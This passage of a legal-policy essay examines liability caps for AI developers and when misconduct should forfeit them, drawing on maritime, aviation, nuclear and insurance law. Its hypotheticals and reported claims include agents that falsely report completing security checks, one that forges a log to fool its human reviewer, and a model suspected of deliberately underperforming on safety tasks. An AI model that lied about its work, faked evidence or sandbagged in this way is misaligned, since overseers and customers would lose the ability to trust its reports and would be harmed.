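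Hindsight makes it harder to judge what a developer knew. A developer with 200 worrying findings on file will nearly always have one that resembles the accident, and the claimants' lawyers will emphasize it to the jury. Judges can partly correct for this by asking how the company ranked its findings at the time. If the 12 false reports in the payments case were near the top of the safety team's list, the warning was apparent without hindsight. If they were number 140 and the team had good reasons for dealing with the first 139 first, the case for recklessness is weak.

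### Warnings from inside the company

Employees' fears can show how people at the company understood evaluation results, which a percentage alone cannot. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described those models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

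The article would be weak evidence in a lawsuit. Its key sources are anonymous, they speak about models in general, and a court would usually treat their statements to a journalist as hearsay. The claimants would need testimony from the employees, or the messages those employees wrote at work.

Accounts also conflict over who was worried. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Being out of touch is nearly a defence under the shipping convention, but it counts against executives under the American shipowners' statute. However, Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher leaving Anthropic, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the people whose knowledge matters most were also the most aware of the risks.

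General warnings about AI safety should count for little. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. If a court could end a liability cap because of such a statement, companies would tell their executives to say nothing, and those whose executives insisted that everything was fine would benefit most. A warning deserves much more weight if it names a model, a behaviour and something managers could do about it. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. His concern was about a specific model and his job is to look for such problems, so a manager who received the warning would have reason to investigate, even though it doesn't prove he was right.

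### Getting the evidence into court

American claimants can demand relevant documents from the other side before trial, a process called discovery. Federal courts usually require them first to allege facts that make the claim plausible. System cards and outside tests matter most at this early stage, because they can supply those facts and so help a claimant obtain the developer's internal logs.

The developer will argue that some of those logs are privileged. Lawyer–client privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers in order to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so forwarding the 12 transcripts to a lawyer wouldn't protect them from disclosure. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One invoked this rule to withhold a report that its lawyers had commissioned from a security firm. A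 federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have needed much the same one for business reasons anyway. Routine evaluations before release would be even harder to protect.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than public redactions suggest, because a judge can let the claimants' lawyers and experts read confidential material without publishing it. Redactions cause more problems earlier, when a claimant is trying to find out whether there is a case. California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

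Laws on incident reporting create another set of dated records:

| Rules | When they apply | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; the EU has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

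A company that reports an incident on 3 June can't later deny that it knew by then. But victims may not see the report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and a claimant would have to get them through discovery. California's definition of a reportable incident also excludes a model's deception of its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. The 12 false reports might therefore never count as one, even though they are the best evidence in the case.

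Duties to keep test records vary more. The EU code asks signatories to keep their main safety documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record each test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it, and to keep those records until five years after they withdrew the model. The amended act, which follows California's law more closely, dropped that requirement. This was a loss for claimants, since a summary can't show whether a test was realistic.

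SB 53 also helps to establish what leaders knew. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to a public authority or to someone inside the company with the power to address it. It doesn't specifically protect them for talking to journalists, as Mills's sources did. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and pass its disclosures to their officers and directors at least every quarter. Once directors have received a warning this way, they will struggle to claim that only junior staff knew about it. However, a dangerous agent could keep running for up to three months before the warning reaches them.

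### The presumptions in the EU's product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with missing evidence more directly. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems.

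If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

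None of them concerns the company's state of mind, because liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. The 1985 directive it replaced let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at no less than €70 million. The new directive has no such option, so it needs no forfeiture rule. A companion proposal on AI liability would have let courts presume a breach of the duty of care when a defendant withheld evidence, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

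The directive protects only individuals, and it excludes damage to property that they use solely for work. A patient injured by a model could rely on it, but Hugging Face or a hospital company that had lost its records could not.

### Would using evaluations as proof punish testing?

If a test result could cost a developer billions of dollars, its lawyers may prefer that nobody run the test. Some evidence suggests that legal risk already affects what developers write down. A lawyer told TechCrunch, in a report relayed by ZURB, that a too-specific promise about containing a model becomes a deceptive-marketing claim if the company breaks it. That evidence concerns published plans, not tests. Developers also have commercial reasons to test, since customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. And in September, with the Hugging Face intrusion still in the news, OpenAI published more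 about its failures, including six misbehaviour reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

The cap can discourage testing even if nobody uses the results in court. Suppose the payments agent has a 5% chance of a dangerous habit, and the habit has a 10% chance of causing a $5 billion loss for which the developer would be liable. A test costs $1 million, and fixing the habit would cost another $40 million, so testing and fixing the habit if it is found costs $3 million on average. Skipping the test would cost the developer $25 million on average without a cap, but only $2.5 million with a $500 million cap, so the cap makes it cheaper not to test.

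In this example, under a forfeiture rule based on actual knowledge, testing adds to the liability of a developer that finds the habit and releases the agent anyway, but not of one that fixes it. Honest developers have one legitimate fear, that a court looking back after a disaster will decide a reasonable repair wasn't enough. A legislature would still have to give developers a reason to start testing.

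A fixed list of mandatory tests goes out of date. Testing would stay relevant for longer if developers had to replay a sample of past use with each new model, since the sample would change as customers' habits changed.

A legislature could also protect developers that test in good faith by letting them keep the cap if they respond properly to a bad result. American environmental regulators have offered similar protection for decades. Under its audit policy, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation voluntarily, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, normally within 60. Texas keeps some companies' environmental audits out of court, but a company loses that privilege if it doesn't promptly try to correct what it found. An AI law could set similar conditions. To keep the cap, a developer would have to record the result, tell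 a responsible manager and take reasonable precautions by a deadline. It would lose the cap if it ignored the result or kept the agent in dangerous work while deciding what to do.

That is better than making evaluations secret. A full privilege would encourage frank testing, but it would also hide the 12 transcripts from the people the agent harmed. The federal patient-safety law of 2005 offers a compromise by protecting analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organisations, but not patients' own medical records. A similar rule for AI developers would leave transcripts and test scores unprotected, like medical records, while a frank internal discussion of what went wrong could stay confidential.

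Finally, a court could assume that a missing test would have gone against the developer (an adverse inference), as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would allow for missing records. Ordinary law only partly allows this. Federal judges can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them, but that rule doesn't cover tests that nobody ran. A Californian case from 1970, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, comes closer to covering them. A father and son drowned, unseen, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. The state's Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

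Skipping an evaluation likewise removes both a safeguard and evidence of what the developer would have learned. The inference needs limits, because after an accident claimants can always think of one more test. It should apply only to tests that the law required, that comparable developers routinely ran, or that the company's own earlier results gave it reason to run. Under the third condition, the developer that saw 12 lies in 400 runs and cancelled the longer test would have to prove what that test would have found.

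## How the cases differ and what a forfeiture rule for AI has to decide

The eleven existing or proposed shields below differ widely in how a defendant can lose them.

| Shield | State of mind that ends it | What the defendant must have known | Whose knowledge counts | Who has to prove it | What ends it without any state of mind | What the defendant loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping convention, 1976 | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge | That this type of loss would probably follow, on the latest English reading | The owner's own | Claimant | Nothing | The cap |
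| Hague air rules, 1955 | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge | That damage would probably follow | The airline's, its staff's and its agents' | Claimant | Failing to give the passenger a proper ticket | The cap |
| Montreal Convention, 1999 (death and injury) | Negligence | Nothing | The conduct of the airline, its staff and its agents counts | The airline must prove it was not at fault | Nothing | The limit on losses above the threshold |
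| US shipowners' statute, 1851 | Actual or constructive knowledge | The fault that caused the loss | That of managers in charge of the work; also the master's, for deaths and injuries | Claimant proves fault; owner proves it lacked knowledge | Nothing | The cap |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Nothing, for gross negligence as the judge in the BP case read it | The company's, its staff's and most contractors' | Usually the claimant | Breaking a safety regulation; refusing officials' requests or orders | The cap on damages |
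| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | None | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small-aircraft statute, 1994 | Knowing deception of the regulator | The safety information it misstated or held back | The maker's, without saying who that includes | Claimant | Nothing | The bar on lawsuits over older aircraft |
| PREP Act, 2005 | Wilful misconduct | That it had no justification; the risk must be known or obvious | That of the company or person sued | Claimant, by clear and convincing evidence | Nothing | Immunity, for death and serious injury only |
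| Copyright safe harbour for hosts, 1998 | Actual or "red flag" knowledge, or wilful blindness | Specific infringing material | The host's, without saying who that includes | Host for its policies; often the copyright owner for knowledge | Having no working policy on repeat infringers | Protection for the known material, or for everything if the policy fails |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | Intent or recklessness, undefined | Probably a risk of catastrophic harm | Unclear | Unclear | Not publishing a safety protocol and report | Immunity for catastrophes |
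| RISE Act (proposed) | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, undefined | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Missing or late disclosures | Immunity for errors in professional use |

High caps usually come with forfeiture tests that are hard to meet. The 1976 shipping convention raised the caps and made them much harder to break, and no misconduct can break the nuclear cap of more than $16 billion. The American shipowners' statute has a very low cap that owners lose easily. Insurance explains much of this, because an insurer can promise a large sum more cheaply if courts rarely go beyond it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) ties the nuclear cap to the insurance available to the industry. That lets victims collect quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage a reactor can do.

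Some regimes combine a low limit with a strict test for breaking it. The Hague rules limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death to about $16,600 and made that limit very hard to break. The Montreal Convention later dropped both the limit and the test for deaths and injuries. The PREP Act's immunity is also hard to overcome, but the Act set up a public compensation fund. SB 3444 offered victims of a catastrophe no fund or guaranteed sum, and they would have recovered nothing from the developer unless they proved that it was reckless or had failed to publish what the bill required.

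Claimants can prove forfeiture most easily when it depends on what the company did. They can show that an oil company refused an order, or that Cox reconnected repeat infringers, without proving what a manager was thinking. But such rules can punish a small lapse as severely as a large one, and a company can sometimes comply with them without making anyone safer.

### What a cap does to the incentive to take care

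Suppose a developer's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The developer could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $30 million a year on people to check the agent's riskiest actions. That would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so the precaution is worth its cost to society.

Without a cap, spending $30 million on the precaution cuts the developer's expected liability from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the precaution saves more than it costs. With a firm cap of $1 billion, it cuts expected liability only from $10 million to $5 million, so a developer that cares only about money will skip it.

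Now suppose that skipping the precaution forfeits the cap, but only if the claimants can prove it. If their chance of success is q, the developer's expected yearly costs are:

- Skipping the precaution: 1% × ($1 billion + q × $9 billion) = $10 million + q × $90 million
- Taking it: $30 million + 0.5% × $1 billion = $35 million

Taking the precaution is cheaper once q exceeds 25/90, or about 28%. A forfeiture rule can therefore work even if most claimants fail to prove their case.

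The shipping convention probably doesn't come close to 28%. Besides the single English case in which claimants broke its limit, the CML CMI Database mentions only two in which they avoided defeat before trial. These figures don't give a success rate, since people with weak cases often don't sue. But they would give a shipowner's managers little reason to spend $30 million a year.

The 28% figure assumes that the developer owes damages up to the cap whether or not it takes the precaution. If the precaution cleared the developer of negligence, the developer would owe nothing after an accident, and the threshold would fall to about 22%. The figure also assumes that courts never take the cap away from a careful developer. If they wrongly did so in 20% of accidents, the threshold would rise to about 38%, because being careful would protect the developer less. Reputation gives the developer another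 reason to be careful. Insurance weakens the incentive unless the insurer charges careful developers less.

A bigger problem is that the developer may not have $10 billion. Forfeiture raises what the developer owes, but the developer can't lose more than it has. The same is true if the law raises the cap after misconduct instead of removing it.

| Most the developer can lose after forfeiture | Chance of forfeiture needed to make the precaution pay |
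|---|---|
| $10 billion | 28% |
| $6 billion | 50% |
| $4 billion | 83% |
| Less than $3.5 billion | Even certain forfeiture is not enough |

A cap that can be lost may work better than unlimited liability for a moderately wealthy developer. Without a cap, a developer with $5 billion in assets won't spend $30 million a year on a precaution that reduces its expected liability by only $25 million. If it has a $1 billion cap that it is certain to lose by skipping the precaution, skipping costs it $50 million a year and taking the precaution costs $35 million, so it takes the precaution to keep the cap.

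Ramakrishnan uses similar reasoning to prefer negligence to strict liability when a developer might go bankrupt. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on basic safety, which leaves a 1% risk, $50 million on advanced safety, which leaves 0.5%, or $200 million on comprehensive safety, which leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability, it would lose its $5 billion if the harm occurred, whichever option it had chosen. Basic safety is therefore the cheapest option, at $60 million including the expected loss, compared with $75 million for advanced safety and $205 million for comprehensive safety.

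Under negligence, a developer that expects the advanced option to satisfy a court chooses it, because it then pays $50 million and owes nothing after an accident. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive option. But on his figures that incentive is too weak, because even if only the comprehensive option would satisfy a court, the developer does better by spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy. A forfeiture rule has the same weakness if it demands precautions that cost more than the developer expects to lose without them.

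### Three developers with the same accident

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell similar agents. In each case the agent falsely reports that it has completed a security check, thieves get in, and customers lose $10 billion. The liability cap is $1 billion.

Alder had found 12 such lies in 400 test runs. Its head of safety warned the chief executive in writing that customers could lose billions, and the chief executive released the agent unchanged to meet a launch date. Birch had tested whether its agent could do the work but not whether the agent lied about the work. An engineer once proposed testing for lies and got no reply. Cedar had also found 12 lies, published them, and made a person approve every security report. The agent then produced a convincing fake log, and the person approved it.

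| Rule for losing the cap | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention recklessness | Probably keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Gross negligence | Probably loses it | Could go either way | Keeps it |
| Breach of its own safety protocol | Depends on what it promised | Keeps it if it promised no such test | Keeps it, unless a small slip counts as a breach |
| Concealment | Loses it only if it hid the results | Keeps it | Keeps it |
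| Cap that rises with fault | Owes the most | Probably owes more than the basic cap | Owes up to the basic cap |

The convention test gives the worst results. Alder's chief executive clearly counts as the company and knew that a disaster was possible, but had not been warned that it was probable. So Alder would probably owe no more than Cedar, despite having spent nothing on the problem.

A gross negligence test separates Alder from Cedar without requiring proof of what Alder's chief executive expected. Birch is harder to classify. Other frontier developers publish results from tests for deception, so running none looks like a serious departure from normal practice. Birch would reply that developers haven't agreed on which tests an agent needs, and that one unanswered suggestion doesn't show extreme carelessness.

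Some developers already accept that gross negligence limits their protection against claims by paying customers. According to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, the liability cap in OpenAI's business terms has an exception for gross negligence, and xAI's enterprise terms make exceptions for both gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Under a statute with a convention-style test, a stranger harmed by an agent would have a weaker claim than a customer who signed a contract and could have chosen another supplier. Customers may not be well protected either. The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that developers use business contracts to pass liability to companies with little ability to test the models.

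A rule based on the developer's own protocol can punish the wrong company. Suppose Cedar's protocol promised that its reviewer would spend at least ten minutes on each report, and the reviewer spent eight on the one that mattered. Cedar could lose $9 billion of protection because its reviewer fell two minutes short, while Birch, which promised no test for lying, kept its protection. Requiring a serious breach that caused the loss would help Cedar, but Birch would still keep its protection.

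A rule based on concealment has a different gap. It would miss Birch, which had no results to hide, and Alder could keep its cap by publishing what it found. A statute could partly close the gap for Birch by requiring developers to list the important tests they didn't run and explain why. A false or missing entry would then count as concealment, and an accurate one would at least warn customers.

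### Caps that rise with fault

A graduated cap gives a court options between full protection and none. For example, the developer could owe up to $1 billion for ordinary negligence, up to $4 billion for gross negligence and the whole loss for consciously disregarding a serious risk. Cedar would owe at most $1 billion, Birch might owe $4 billion, and Alder would probably owe all $10 billion.

Since 2009, American health-privacy law has graded penalties in a similar way. It is most lenient with a company that could not reasonably have known of a violation, stricter with one that should have known, and strictest with one guilty of wilful neglect. Even for wilful neglect, the minimum penalty is much lower if the company fixes the violation within 30 days. This gives a company that has already behaved badly more reason to stop than it would have under a cap that disappears completely on the first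 day of misconduct.

Graduated caps weaken the incentive to take care if the middle tier is too low. If a developer risks only the $4 billion tier, the $30 million precaution pays for itself only when the chance of reaching that tier is at least 83%. Claimants who start with a system card are unlikely to succeed that often. The middle tier should therefore be high, or the developer should have to prove that it wasn't grossly negligent. Courts may be more willing to find gross negligence if the finding doesn't remove the whole cap, but each extra tier adds another boundary for lawyers to dispute.

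The cap can also depend on the size of the loss. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a safe harbour for users' misuse of a model might cover only incidents below a fixed threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, the protection could end, or a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless claimants proved otherwise. This is much better than SB 3444, whose protection began at $1 billion, because developers have most reason to prevent the largest losses. But a threshold based only on the size of the loss would treat Alder and Cedar the same way.

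Regulators can reward a developer like Cedar more directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that reduce penalties or grant immunity when a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. Reduced penalties are easier to justify than immunity from victims' claims, because the government gives up only its own money and victims can still claim compensation.

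### Weil's punitive damages

Any cap is hard to reconcile with Gabriel Weil's main proposal for catastrophic risk. Courts can't make a developer pay for a disaster that kills everyone or bankrupts the company, so *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging the developer for that risk in advance, through punitive damages when a smaller accident happens.

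Suppose an agent destroys $100 million of data, and experts estimate that each accident of this kind comes with a 1 in 200 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $5 billion. Under Weil's approach, the developer could owe $5 billion in punitive damages on top of the $100 million. A $1 billion cap on all damages would remove most of that liability.

A forfeiture rule based on recklessness wouldn't restore it, because Weil wants these damages to apply to careful developers too. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he accepts that courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that they have no precedent for basing the sum on harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. American courts would also need to accept the size of the award. In 2003 the Supreme Court warned that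 few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and this one would be fifty times the compensation.

The hardest part is estimating the 1 in 200. A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would limit the damages to cases where the best ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. That limit is sensible, but a court would have to compare precautions against the small accident with precautions against a catastrophe nobody has seen. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil concedes that liability deals poorly with a catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents that serve as warnings.

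### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law can cover the decision to release a dangerous model. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask narrow questions, such as whether a developer used established safety practices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil therefore prefers strict liability, which makes the developer consider the whole risk.

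Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 House of Lords case that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan's seems the better account of what courts can do. If it is right, a careless decision to release a model can also be grossly negligent, and the developer can forfeit a cap even if no extra safeguard would have made the model safe.

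Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would avoid the argument in some cases. As Weil describes it, a developer would be liable if its model did something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended or could have foreseen it. Where the wrong depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the model had that state of mind if it would infer it of a person who did the same thing. A legislature that added a cap to such a law would need to keep this presumption out of the forfeiture test, or even Cedar could lose its cap because a court presumed that its model had lied deliberately.

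Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine to address the problem of proof. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as stealing a stranger's property, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks the doctrine matters because claimants may struggle to find independent experts. Many outside testers used to work at frontier companies, and their organisations depend on those companies for access to models.

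The doctrine helps claimants win damages up to the cap, but it wouldn't lift a cap that can be lifted only by proving gross negligence. A legislature could extend the stronger version of the doctrine to gross negligence, so that after an obvious malfunction the developer would have to prove it wasn't grossly negligent. The developer's lawyers would then have to produce the warnings and release decisions, and Alder's file would be very damaging. This would be one way to raise the chance of forfeiture above 28%.

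Some claimants may have no claim against the developer, in which case removing a cap wouldn't help them. Negligence law generally gives little protection against purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the developer might owe that consumer nothing. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty of care where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. A statute that caps liability for AI agents could also create that duty.

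He also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that harm someone without having taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or without having hired competent independent investigators. Another version would penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used, if the omission plausibly caused a catastrophe. These rules would apply to Birch without anyone having to prove what it suspected. In some cases he would make officers and directors personally liable. They couldn't pay for a $10 billion loss, but they would have something to lose even if the company was going bankrupt anyway.

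### The case for predictable limits

Trout defends a cap, arguing that premiums for uncertain and possibly enormous losses would otherwise be prohibitive. His proposal to make developers alone liable would also reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money to a single policy, because an insurer that might have to pay for the developer, its cloud provider and its customers after one accident would have to hold back money for each.

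Forfeiture makes a developer's losses less predictable, but not necessarily its insurer's. An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover owes at most $1 billion, even if a court decides that the developer owes $10 billion. In shipping, by contrast, insurers often sell cover far above the cap, so they have good reason to resist easier forfeiture. For AI, the stronger objection comes from investors, who could lose their whole investment if a court later decides that releasing a model after an ambiguous test result was grossly negligent. Either a narrow or a clear rule on forfeiture would protect them. If a regulator specifies which warnings require action and by when, a developer can know before an accident whether it still has its cap.

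### Who pays once the cap is gone

Most commercial liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, because insurance is meant for losses the policyholder doesn't choose. If it covered deliberate wrongs, careful companies would pay for reckless ones through their premiums, and the reckless ones would have less reason to stop. California law frees an insurer from paying for a policyholder's wilful act, but not for a policyholder's negligence. California and New York also bar insurers from covering punitive damages, so compulsory insurance wouldn't cover the punitive damages Weil proposes there unless the law changed.

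A claimant who breaks a cap by proving deliberate or knowing misconduct may also give the insurer a defence against paying. In 2021, the member states of the 1976 shipping convention adopted an official interpretation that makes this overlap explicit. Schwampe argues in *Resolutions on Unified Interpretations on the test for breaking the shipowner’s right* that a claimant therefore cannot consistently claim unlimited liability and try to collect it from the owner's liability insurer.

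Suppose the loss is again $10 billion, the cap is $1 billion, and the developer has $1 billion of insurance. Ignoring legal costs and other creditors, the victims can collect:

| Developer's own assets | Cap stands | Cap broken, insurer refuses to pay | Cap broken, insurer still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $1 billion | $400 million | $1.4 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
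| $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion |

Victims of the poorest developer lose $600 million if they prove that it behaved badly, so their lawyers would do better to allege only negligence. Even with a richer developer, both sides have a reason to settle before a court decides what its managers knew, because a finding against the developer could cost the victims the insurance money and the developer all its other assets. That may be part of why so many cases like the Dali's end without a ruling on the cap.

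A forfeiture test based on gross negligence reduces the problem if the law or the policy keeps gross negligence insured. Some policies exclude it, so an AI statute would have to decide whether victims can lose compensation when an insurer refuses to pay.

Some laws let victims claim directly from the insurer. Under the 1992 convention on oil pollution, the insurer can rely on the owner's cap even if the owner has lost it, but must pay up to that amount unless the owner itself was guilty of wilful misconduct. The British motor insurance system can compensate victims even when the driver harmed them deliberately. In 1964 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, had to pay a security officer whom such a driver had intentionally injured.

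An AI statute could follow the motor rule and make the insurer pay victims up to the compulsory amount, whatever the developer did. The insurer could then recover the money from a developer guilty of deliberate misconduct, but its claim should rank behind the victims'. Otherwise an insurer that had paid $1 billion would compete with them for the developer's last $400 million. The statute should also ban clauses that require the developer to pay victims before the insurer owes anything, because a bankrupt developer can't pay them. British law already disregards such clauses, although in marine insurance it does so only for deaths and injuries.

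Compulsory insurance is also worth little if the insurer has no money of its own. Trout would bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the developer that owns it. If the developer fails, its captive may fail too.

A compensation fund can pay victims without settling who was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that international nuclear agreements combine compulsory insurance with limits on liability because private insurers can provide only a limited amount of cover. The agreements also set deadlines for claims, which could be a serious problem for AI if an agent damaged a company's records and nobody noticed for years.

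With a fund, forfeiture becomes mainly a dispute between the fund and the developer. The fund pays the hospital or the robbed customer, then sues to recover the money if the developer behaved badly enough to lose its cap. The fund would have more time, money and expertise than most victims to find out what the developer's managers knew. If a levy on all frontier developers financed the fund, Cedar would have good reason to want it to win against Alder.
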